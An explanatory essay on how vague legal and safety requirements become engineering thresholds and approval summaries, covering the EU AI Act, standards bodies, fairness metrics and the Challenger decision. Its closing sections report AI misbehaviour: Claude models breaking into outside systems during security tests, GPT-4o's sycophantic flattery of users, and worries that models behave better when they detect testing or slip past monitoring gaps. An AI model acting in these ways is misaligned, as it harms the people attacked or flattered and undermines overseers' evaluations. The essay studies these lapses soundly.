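By this measure, a product that does nothing scores best. A competent data scientist would notice this and use sensitivity and specificity instead, but under Article 15 the maker chooses the metrics and must declare them, along with the levels achieved, in the instructions for use.

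The next decision is where to set the threshold for alerts. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert when the score reaches a cut-off. Moving from the present cut-off to the higher one would save the nurses about 18 hours a month and miss three more infected patients. Either cut-off could be described as "appropriate". The maker decides, and in a small company this may mean one engineer. The nurses who would do the checking have a say only if somebody invites them. In the code, the decision looks like `if score >= 62: send_alert()`, and a programmer who later changes 62 to 70 can't tell from that line that patients depend on it.

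To test the software, the engineers need a set of patients and a rule for passing. If they try it on 500 infected patients and it catches 475, its measured sensitivity is 95 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be 93. To be reasonably sure that the true figure is at least 95 per cent, they would want it to catch about 485. Article 9 requires makers to test against metrics and thresholds that they fixed beforehand, so the company chooses the threshold but can't lower it after seeing the results.

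### "Acceptable" risk and "effective" oversight

Article 9 also requires that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges. Since the maker runs the risk management process, the maker does the judging. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, points out in *Bias baked in* (2025) that for most high-risk systems the maker also carries out the conformity assessment itself.

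Many companies use a risk matrix to turn "acceptable" into a number. Suppose the alert's maker scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and accepts any risk that scores below 12. A missed infection gets 5 for severity but only 2 for likelihood, because the software misses one patient in a thousand. The score is 10, so an engineer records the risk as acceptable and closes the ticket.

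But if 200 hospitals of the same size buy the software, it will miss 2,400 infected patients a year. Some of them would have gone unnoticed without the software too, so this isn't a count of deaths it causes. The answer therefore depends on whether the company counts by patient, by hospital or across all its customers, and the Act doesn't specify which. Under the ISO definition that Singhal reports, society's current values determine what risk is tolerable, but here the person who designed the form determined it by picking 12.

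Engineering requirements can also leave out the patient's circumstances on the ward. Article 9 covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. It probably doesn't cover the risk of having one nurse for two wards on a night shift.

The requirement for human oversight loses more of its meaning than the accuracy requirement does when engineers translate it into specifications. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. This includes four abilities: the overseer should understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and be able to override or stop it. Override and stop controls are easy to build. An engineer can add a "dismiss alert" button, check that it works and close the ticket.

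Finding out whether oversight is effective would take a different sort of test. The maker could give thirty nurses a simulated shift with some wrong alerts and some missing ones, and count how many of these errors they caught. This would cost far more than adding a button, and the result would depend on how busy the simulated shift was. The Act separately requires the hospital to assign overseers who have the competence, training and authority for the job. Because the maker is responsible for the button and the hospital for the nurse, both could meet their duties without anyone testing the two together.

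### The standards that should settle these words

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that EU legislation since 1985 has set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. After the Commission has approved a standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat its product as complying with the matching part of the law. A company may prove compliance in some other way, but few will want to, so Callon would probably call the standard an obligatory passage point.

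No harmonised standard yet covers accuracy, risk or oversight. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work on AI systems, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The rest were still in development.

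Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for systems used in the listed sensitive areas now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only postpone the problem. She thinks the Act requires too much of companies, but a supporter of strict rules could also complain about the lost time.

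A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, writes the standards. Its members belong to national delegations, and an international company can join the delegation of each country where it has a branch. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they took part:

| Background | People | Share |
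|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55 per cent of the experts. But the European Commission, which holds no official figures, cited to the Ombudsman a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. Two months earlier, the Commission had accepted that industry was still in the majority, in a written answer quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory.

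Both counts could have been made in good faith. People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical, and the same goes for people who answer questionnaires. Much of the gap could also come from consultants calling themselves "independents". If all 24 did so, and the 29 others came from public bodies and the like, 62 per cent of the same 143 people would count as non-industry. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them. One expert told the campaigners about seeing delegates from seven countries raise their hands in agreement, until "you realise they all have the same line manager".

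The European Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical knowledge, and that companies will use the result. This is a fair point, and companies don't hold every position of influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management, trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness, and consumer representatives sit in all the working groups. But when a question has no technical answer, such as how many patients a system may miss, an engineer from a software company knows no more than a nurse and has more to gain from a lenient answer.

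Seven Commission officials observe the committee without a vote. They explain the Act but don't draft standards. Before approving a standard, the Commission checks it against a list of criteria, two of which bear on the hospital: tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Both criteria make sense for product law, but they suit a stop button much better than the question of whether a tired nurse will press it.

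In the same reply, the Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could serve as the standard for the Act's rule on quality management. It decided that it could not, because the two define "risk" differently. The ISO standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which for a company might be a lost contract, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

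Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy of the standard-setting process. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not yet law, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing them. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, but the public can't find out who argued for which threshold. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. It also suggested ways to make the process more open. Karen Yeung, a professor quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, wants the Commission to issue "common specifications" after a public debate. The Commission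 told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but might publish guidance to fill the gaps.

### Fourteen requirements in ninety minutes

In the meantime, companies that want to prepare have to work from the legal text. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how one startup did so. The startup makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers, and has about ten people in development and related jobs. It already held the ISO 42001 certificate. Its products are not high-risk, but its leaders wanted to be ready in case future ones are.

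Jarvers, the study's first author and the firm's AI governance officer, condensed the articles that concern developers into 14 requirements under six headings. In earlier work, he had consulted legal scholars about the unclear passages. He discussed the requirements with the chief technology officer. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner met for a workshop. None of them was a lawyer. The workshop lasted 90 minutes, the most paid time management would allow.

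After a short introduction to the Act, three groups took two headings each. They wrote down what the firm already did, what the product needed, and what they might do about each requirement. Then everyone placed the ideas on a chart of impact against effort. Afterwards the two researchers refined the results, agreed a twelve-month plan with the chief technology officer, and entered the actions as tickets in the software the developers use for all their other work.

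Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns in how the developers responded. In the first, convergence, a legal duty matched something the team already wanted. For example, the Act requires automatic logs, and the developers had been hoping for a way to trace errors that customers described badly. In the second, existing practice, the team found that it already complied. In the third, disconnection, duties seemed unrelated to improving the product, either because they looked like paperwork or because nobody could tell what they meant for the company. Technical documentation, data governance and risk management fell into this group.

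The researchers followed one ticket of each kind for eight weeks.

| Duty | First ticket | Time spent | Developers' view | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs (Article 12) | Install a tool that records each step the AI takes | 32 hours | Already helping with customers' errors | The logs identify the customer's organisation, but not the person who checked a result |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Check the existing notices | 2 hours | Already done | Nothing |
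| Document the system (Article 11) | Draw diagrams of its structure | 8 hours | "Negligible" value beyond compliance | Most of the documentation; the EU's promised short template for small firms had not appeared |

Even the popular ticket hit a technical problem on the first day of installation. The chief technology officer allowed only one more day for the installation because a customer was waiting for a delivery.

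On the chart, transparency and human oversight were quick wins, with high impact for little effort. Testing and monitoring performance had high impact but needed a lot of work. The three disconnected duties were in a corner labelled "Money Pit". According to Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, the ranking reflects who the developers thought would benefit. The developers valued duties that helped users or themselves, and saw little point in those that seemed to help only auditors.

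This is understandable, but risk management is the part of the Act that requires a judgement on whether the remaining risk to other people is acceptable. Developers already look for risks whenever they debug or review code, so a formal process felt like a rigid copy of that work. The main use of a formal process is to let people outside the company check the developers' judgement, and nobody from outside was there to ask for it. The researchers accept that outside oversight needs the evidence such a process produces.

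Under the first tickets for the three articles discussed above, the team was to document its existing methods for evaluating accuracy, update its existing risk management system, and describe human oversight with screenshots and diagrams. Later actions include more tests with customers' data and warnings against relying too heavily on the AI, but none of the listed actions sets an accuracy threshold or a level of acceptable risk. A firm with no high-risk product can postpone those decisions, but a firm that has one could follow the same procedure and still not have decided what "appropriate" means.

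In the survey after the workshop, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources. Some still came to see governance more favorably, and one wrote of now seeing it "less like a necessary evil". The survey asked for names, and the colleague whose job was governance would read the answers, so people were probably a little polite. That makes the complaint about time and resources more convincing than the praise.

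The study covers one workshop at one willing company, and it can't show whether the developers' interest lasted. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge this, and also that developers can produce a plan they like that does not satisfy the law. Even after Jarvers had simplified the requirements, one participant remarked that they "could mean everything and nothing". A lawyer at the workshop might have caught a misreading early, as might an authority supervising the trial of a new system in a regulatory sandbox.

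### How developers read privacy rules

Privacy law has a longer record of this kind of misreading, because developers have been receiving rules from privacy lawyers for decades. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (2014), Massey, Rutledge and colleagues gave 17 technologists and policy analysts on a graduate course 104 lines of American health-records law and a list of types of ambiguity. In 50 minutes, the participants found about 33 ambiguities each, or one every three lines. They had been told to look for them, and a lawyer would resolve many by reading the rest of the statute. A developer with a deadline may miss them and code the first meaning that comes to mind.

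That first meaning tends to come from the developer's own field. Hadar, Hasson and colleagues (2018) interviewed 27 developers for *Privacy by Designers* and found that they discussed privacy in the vocabulary of data security and thought mostly of outsiders breaking in. A privacy lawyer is at least as concerned with what the company itself does with the data. One rule, for example, lets a company use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them. A developer who hears "protect the data" will encrypt the customer database. This does some good, but the marketing department has the key and can still use customers' medical details to sell them things, which the rule was meant to prevent.

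What people say in interviews doesn't always match how they design, so Senarath and Arachchilage (2018), in *Why Developers Cannot Embed Privacy into Software Systems*, gave 36 developers a design task with instructions to build privacy in. The developers had trouble connecting the instructions to techniques they knew, and felt that privacy conflicted with what the system was supposed to do. The instructions were correct, but a principle such as collecting as little data as possible doesn't specify which fields to delete from a form.

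Some engineers also doubt that this is their job. For *Engineering Privacy by Design*, Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019) interviewed six senior engineers, who described a lack of responsibility and control, and frustration in dealing with lawyers. Six engineers are too few to represent the profession, but their answers fit those of the startup's developers, who cared about the duties they could connect with their own work.

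Hadar and colleagues found that an organisation's attitude to privacy, which it can change, strongly influenced what its developers did. This suggests that clearer legal text won't be enough if managers treat privacy as a formality.

### The four-fifths rule

Developers can also read a rule correctly, turn it into a precise number, and still distort it. The best-documented case comes from American employment law. In 1978, federal agencies published guidelines on hiring tests that included a rule of thumb. The agencies generally regard a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the test disadvantages that group.

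Suppose an employer's software invites 60 per cent of male applicants to an interview and 45 per cent of female applicants.

45 ÷ 60 = 0.75

A fairness tool will flag the software because the ratio is below 0.8. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) defined disparate impact, the legal term for this kind of discrimination, by the four-fifths ratio. The "disparate impact" function in IBM's widely used toolkit AI Fairness 360 returns this ratio.

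In *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue that computer scientists took one part of the legal test for disparate impact, called it "disparate impact", and built it into software. The agencies had offered the four-fifths rule as a guide to which cases deserved a closer look. As a metric, it became almost like a legal requirement, so that a ratio of 0.79 seemed forbidden and 0.81 permitted.

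At every stage, the law requires more than the ratio, which doesn't show whether chance could explain a difference. Under the guidelines, a difference might not count if it rests on small numbers, and a smaller one might count if it is statistically and practically significant. The US Supreme Court has treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a sign that chance is an unlikely explanation.

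| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | Fairness tool | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | Flags it | 0.9 |
| 400 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | Flags it | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 60% and 50% | 0.83 | Passes it | 4.5 |

With 20 applicants in each group, the difference is three people and may well be luck, but with 1,000 in each group, the tool passes despite a gap that is very unlikely to be luck.

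A convincing gap between two selection rates is also only the start of a case, and no function can calculate the rest from those rates. The employer can answer that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. A warehouse that requires people to lift heavy boxes might succeed with this defense. The applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused to use another test that would have served it as well with less discrimination.

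The obvious fix may even be illegal. An engineer could lower the passing score for women until 48 per cent of them get an interview, which brings the ratio to exactly 0.8 and turns off the warning. But since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests based on sex or race, so an engineer who knows only about the ratio could break the law by correcting it.

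The ratio is useful because it is easy to calculate and can reveal a disparity that nobody would otherwise have looked for. It works well as a reason to call a lawyer, which is roughly how the agencies meant it to be used. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on such disparities, but applicants can still sue under the statute. If they do, the employer's lawyer will need the applicant numbers, the reasons for using the test and the alternatives to it, but the engineers may have kept only the ratio.

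### When courts accept a company's own version

Besides misreading the law, companies can influence how courts interpret it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found this when she studied how companies responded to the United States' 1964 ban on discrimination at work, which didn't explain in detail what employers had to do. Companies introduced visible measures such as anti-discrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) showed that personnel managers recommended grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts had given them much reason to. The courts later came to accept the managers' view.

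*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 to measure how much companies' policies and procedures influenced judges. It distinguished three degrees of influence. A judge may merely mention a policy or procedure, may treat it as relevant to the case, or may defer to it, which means inferring from its existence that the company did not discriminate, without asking whether it worked. Judges deferred more often over the period. They were most likely to do so when the people suing had little power, and when the ruling concerned something that nobody can observe directly.

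Meyer and Rowan explained why companies keep procedures that have little to do with their work. Edelman added that such procedures can change what the law requires. If enough companies have a grievance office, judges begin to see having one as a sign that a company obeys the law, and an employee whose complaint the office never acted on has a weaker case than before.

This evidence is limited because most disputes never reach a written opinion and the sample ends in 1999. Deference can also be justified, since a good grievance procedure does prevent harm and a judge may be right to give the company credit for it. It becomes a problem when a judge gives the same credit to a bad procedure. Courts also don't always defer; in the tugboat case of 1932, following common practice in the trade did not protect the owners from liability.

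Waldman (2020) argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that the same process is happening in privacy law, with privacy officers, impact assessments and records replacing actual protection. The process can start more easily in AI law because the EU wrote the presumption of conformity into the law from the beginning, whereas the judges Edelman studied came to defer over decades without any statute telling them to. The only harmonised standard published so far concerns quality management, so it covers how a company is organised, much like the policies and offices that Edelman studied. It is also hard for a judge to see directly whether an AI system's accuracy is "appropriate". A Texas statute, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation through an internal review and substantially follow the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards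 agency.

Some people on the European standards committee expect the same problem. Kris Shrishak, a specialist at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and a longtime participant in the work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could follow every step for finding bias in its data, comply with the law, "and then the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee, said that standards bodies tend to prescribe processes more than results, which makes results harder to enforce. In Bromley and Powell's terms, this would be a means–ends gap that the law permits.

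European law offers some protection that Edelman's employees lacked. The Commission reviews each standard before it takes effect, and governments and the European Parliament can object to it afterwards. A national authority can also act against an AI system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. To use that power against the infection alert, an authority would have to check what happens on the ward as well as the maker's certificate. No authority has had occasion to do this yet, because the first high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.

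## Turning test results into a statement someone can sign

The people who approve a system usually read someone else's summary of the test results instead of the results themselves, just as the electricity supplier's director read the one-page version. Everyone who shortens the results has a fair reason, since a director can't read hundreds of conversations before signing. But the details they cut first are often the ones that show how much the tests could have missed.

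### From the log to the approval page

Suppose the supplier's chatbot has been running for a year. It still passes every customer who mentions medical equipment to a person, but the company now wants it to answer these customers' simpler questions about power cuts. The obvious danger is that it will tell someone whose oxygen machine has stopped to wait for the power to come back. An engineer tests it on 300 conversations and finds no dangerous answers.

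Her log contains much more. She wrote 30 scenarios, and a language model reworded each one ten times. A second model graded the chatbot's answers and marked four as borderline because they gave the emergency number after a paragraph about compensation. She let them pass. Every test customer wrote in English and explained the problem in the first message.

| Document | What its author writes | What has dropped out |
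|---|---|---|
| Test log | 300 conversations from 30 scenarios, four borderline answers, none dangerous | |
| Engineer's summary | "No dangerous answers found in 300 tests" | The 30 scenarios, the borderline answers, the method of grading |
| Team leader's slide | "No dangerous answers" | The number of tests and the word "found" |
| Risk rating | Likelihood 1 out of 5, severity 5, score 5: "low" | The evidence for the 1 |
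| Approval page | "Safe to extend" | The score, and any sign that somebody estimated it |

The engineer's summary is accurate. Her team leader removes "found" because it sounds evasive on a slide, which turns a description of a search into a claim about the chatbot. The risk manager reads "no dangerous answers" and enters a 1 for likelihood, since the form has no box for doubt. The director's assistant turns the low score into "safe", and the director signs. Everyone after the engineer could defend their wording by pointing to the version they received, but the director now believes something that nobody tested.

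Copying one more clause from each document to the next would have prevented this, because the director would then have read that 300 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 per cent.

### What 300 clean tests can show

If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability p, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance that all 300 go well is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The engineer wants to know how large p could be without making her clean result very surprising. By convention, "very surprising" means a chance below 5 per cent, which gives her 95 per cent confidence in the limit:

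(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Her result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1 per cent. If customers have a million such conversations, up to 10,000 of them could end in dangerous advice. The true number may be zero, but her tests can't distinguish zero from 10,000. Doctors estimate the upper limit on a failure rate by dividing three by the number of tests, a shortcut that Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

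| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result in 300 tests | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |

A chatbot that endangers one customer in 1,000 would pass this test three times out of four. The engineer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000.

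Even the limit of 1 per cent depends on favourable assumptions. If the chatbot treats all ten rewordings of a scenario alike, she has in effect run only 30 tests, and the limit rises to nearly 10 per cent. If a nurse read the log and judged two of the four borderline answers to be dangerous, the limit for 300 independent tests would be about 2 per cent. The formula also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, and no calculation can correct for customers who write in Polish or who mention the oxygen machine only in their fifth message.

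People who search records of real use face a similar problem, because what they find depends on where and how they look. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company chose this method partly to disclose quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

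Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which is much better evidence than the first search provided. Finding the four again was a useful but small check, since a search that finds only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. All four had also occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and a different kind of break-in might be harder to recognise.

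A missing answer can also be miscounted as a "no". In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and cited a survey on how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one in its summary of the survey. It also criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence that had appeared since, but thought the report did not adequately establish this. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. One missing answer matters in a small survey, where even twenty clear "no" answers from a random sample would be consistent with about one in seven colleagues answering "yes".

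Passi and Jackson's *Trust in Data Science* (2018), based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, describes four recurring disagreements about whether to trust a result: whether a number had one clear meaning, whether a result had to fit what people already believed, whether the data were credible, and whether it mattered that nobody could see inside the model. People settled these questions through negotiation and translation as well as calculation. At the time, most such teams built models to predict one outcome, such as which customers would leave, and they could eventually check those predictions against what happened. A chatbot's bad advice may leave no trace in the company's records, so a manager today has even less to check a summary of test results against.

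### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and its seven astronauts died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which two rubber O-rings should have sealed. At the televised hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated how the rubber failed in the cold. Kroll and colleagues point out that some people at NASA and its contractors had known of the danger before the launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan explained why NASA launched anyway.

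The original designers assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it damaged one of them. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, studied the damage, calculated that the ring had margin to spare, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they studied that too and accepted a little more. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them under pressure.

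Her second concept, structural secrecy, is the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing what their colleagues know, even when nobody hides anything. Before each launch, NASA held a series of reviews at successively higher levels. The senior reviewers had to cover the whole shuttle, so they depended on the levels below to select what mattered. Once the engineers had classified O-ring damage as an acceptable risk, there was little reason to spend the senior reviewers' time on it. Like the supplier's director, the senior reviewers received the conclusion with few of the doubts behind it.

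On the evening of 27 January, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, 34 engineers and managers held a teleconference. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature on the coldest flight so far, and they had found soot behind one of the rings afterwards. Marshall's managers objected that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and they pressed for numbers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, couldn't quantify his concern beyond saying that the cold was "away from goodness".

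Thiokol asked for a break, which lasted about half an hour. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided in favor of launching, without the engineers who had argued against it. One of them signed a page and faxed it to NASA. The page acknowledged that the rings would be colder and harder than before, called the temperature data inconclusive, and recommended launching. It included the words "engineering assessment" but omitted the engineers' objection. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign it. NASA's most senior launch officials never learned of the argument.

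The engineers' data was better than it looked that night. The people in the discussion compared only flights with ring damage, and among those, temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage to the comparison.

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

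If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The 24 flights that had returned safely were much weaker evidence than they seemed, because by the formula used for the chatbot, 24 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 12 per cent. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers' estimates went as low as 1 in 100,000, a figure that 24 flights could not have supported.

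Vaughan's critics accept most of these events but dispute what they mean. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that managers had used their power to overrule engineers, and that cultural explanations hide this. Boisjoly and McDonald complained that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof by asking them to show that the boosters would fail. Vaughan argues that hard questioning was normal at Marshall, and that the engineers lost because their case fell short of the standard of proof both sides had long used. She also notes that the same engineers had accepted earlier launches with damaged rings.

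In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte blamed the engineers for failing to plot damage against temperature for every flight. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers didn't have all the temperatures.

Perrow and Vaughan's disagreement affects the remedy. If Vaughan is right, changing what counts as evidence and what gets reported to the next level would help. If Perrow is right, engineers could present perfect charts and still be overruled unless they had the authority to stop a launch. The record of the teleconference fits both views, since the engineers failed to persuade the managers and then had no say in the decision. Vaughan's explanation gained support in 2003, when NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after years of treating damage from falling foam as routine.

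### Good figures and uneasy testers

OpenAI had to weigh similar evidence in April 2025, before releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check. Automatic tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with chat performance and personality. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered questions about subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model at length in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

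OpenAI's automatic tests of the new version looked good, and users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and its published rules for the model discouraged it, but none of the launch tests measured it. Managers had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and they chose to release it.

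The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together had made the model sycophantic. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The same problem weakens the user trial as evidence. People tend to like being flattered, so a trial that measures their approval may give a sycophantic model a higher score instead of exposing the fault.

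Scale was another difficulty. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a change to the model seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 50,000 people in a week, but a trial with 5,000 users would more likely than not include none of them. Even if the trial included one, that person's result would barely change an average.

OpenAI called the release the wrong decision. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was someone's judgement and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version before release, and announce smaller updates along with their known limitations.

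All of this comes from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose. Its account describes in unusual detail how managers weighed figures against testers' unease, but it doesn't show how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If testers feel uneasy about every update, their unease can't help managers decide which ones to launch. OpenAI's promise to block launches on such evidence also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or who can insist on a block.

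Testers in other companies may not even get a hearing. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied red teaming, in which people deliberately provoke an AI system into failing so that its makers can fix the faults. They interviewed 17 people in China, including in-house and outsourced testers, engineers, product managers and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of the work.

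Ren and her co-authors name resistance, inertia and "mediocracy" (ordinarily, rule by the mediocre) as organisational obstacles. They connect these with problems that came up in the interviews: organisations marginalise vulnerable testers, few testing methods start from the people who will use the system, and subtle risks to vulnerable users go unnoticed until after release. Like Bromley and Powell, they warn that a procedure whose results are hard to evaluate can turn into a formality. They also note that a company has reason to withhold bad findings, because publishing them could damage its reputation.

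At the electricity supplier, a finding about frightened customers might therefore be lost before anyone wrote a summary. A tester on a short contract would have to recognise the problem without having met such a customer, then persuade an engineer to log it. Ren and colleagues recommend user research and red teaming throughout development, which would give the tester earlier chances to raise it. They recruited participants through social media and personal recommendations, so their study can show that these obstacles exist but not how common they are. It also provides little evidence about older testers with more standing.

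### The same rating for different reasons

An outside reviewer can sometimes examine the evidence behind the summary. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July. One part covered misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

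Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the long argument behind that one word into eight main claims, much as in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The third claim is that undiscovered severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, but Anthropic words them more cautiously, calling such misalignment "unlikely" in two and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

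Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of hidden misalignment start out even and that each of the four pieces cuts them to a third. Together they cut the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 per cent. But if a single weakness could undermine all four, they might be worth little more than one piece, which would leave odds of 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. Such a weakness could arise if models recognise when they are being tested and behave better then. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may do this more than it believes.

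In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

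Anthropic and METR therefore agreed on "low" but disagreed about how well the evidence supported it. The disagreement may not matter much for a decision about the July models, but it matters for the next model, because METR's reason weakens as models become more capable, whereas good safeguards might continue to work. Someone who saw only the rating wouldn't know this.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A member of the public could read the same rating and main argument and still overestimate the monitoring. The security commentary notes that the report also disclosed that Anthropic had failed to notice, at the time, an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, an automatic filter. During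 such a gap, the absence of alarms from the filter isn't evidence that there was nothing to catch.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or removed parts of it, but did neither. After feedback from the company, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved a method without changing their conclusions. They worked only from the internal report, so they could judge its argument but couldn't investigate the underlying evidence.

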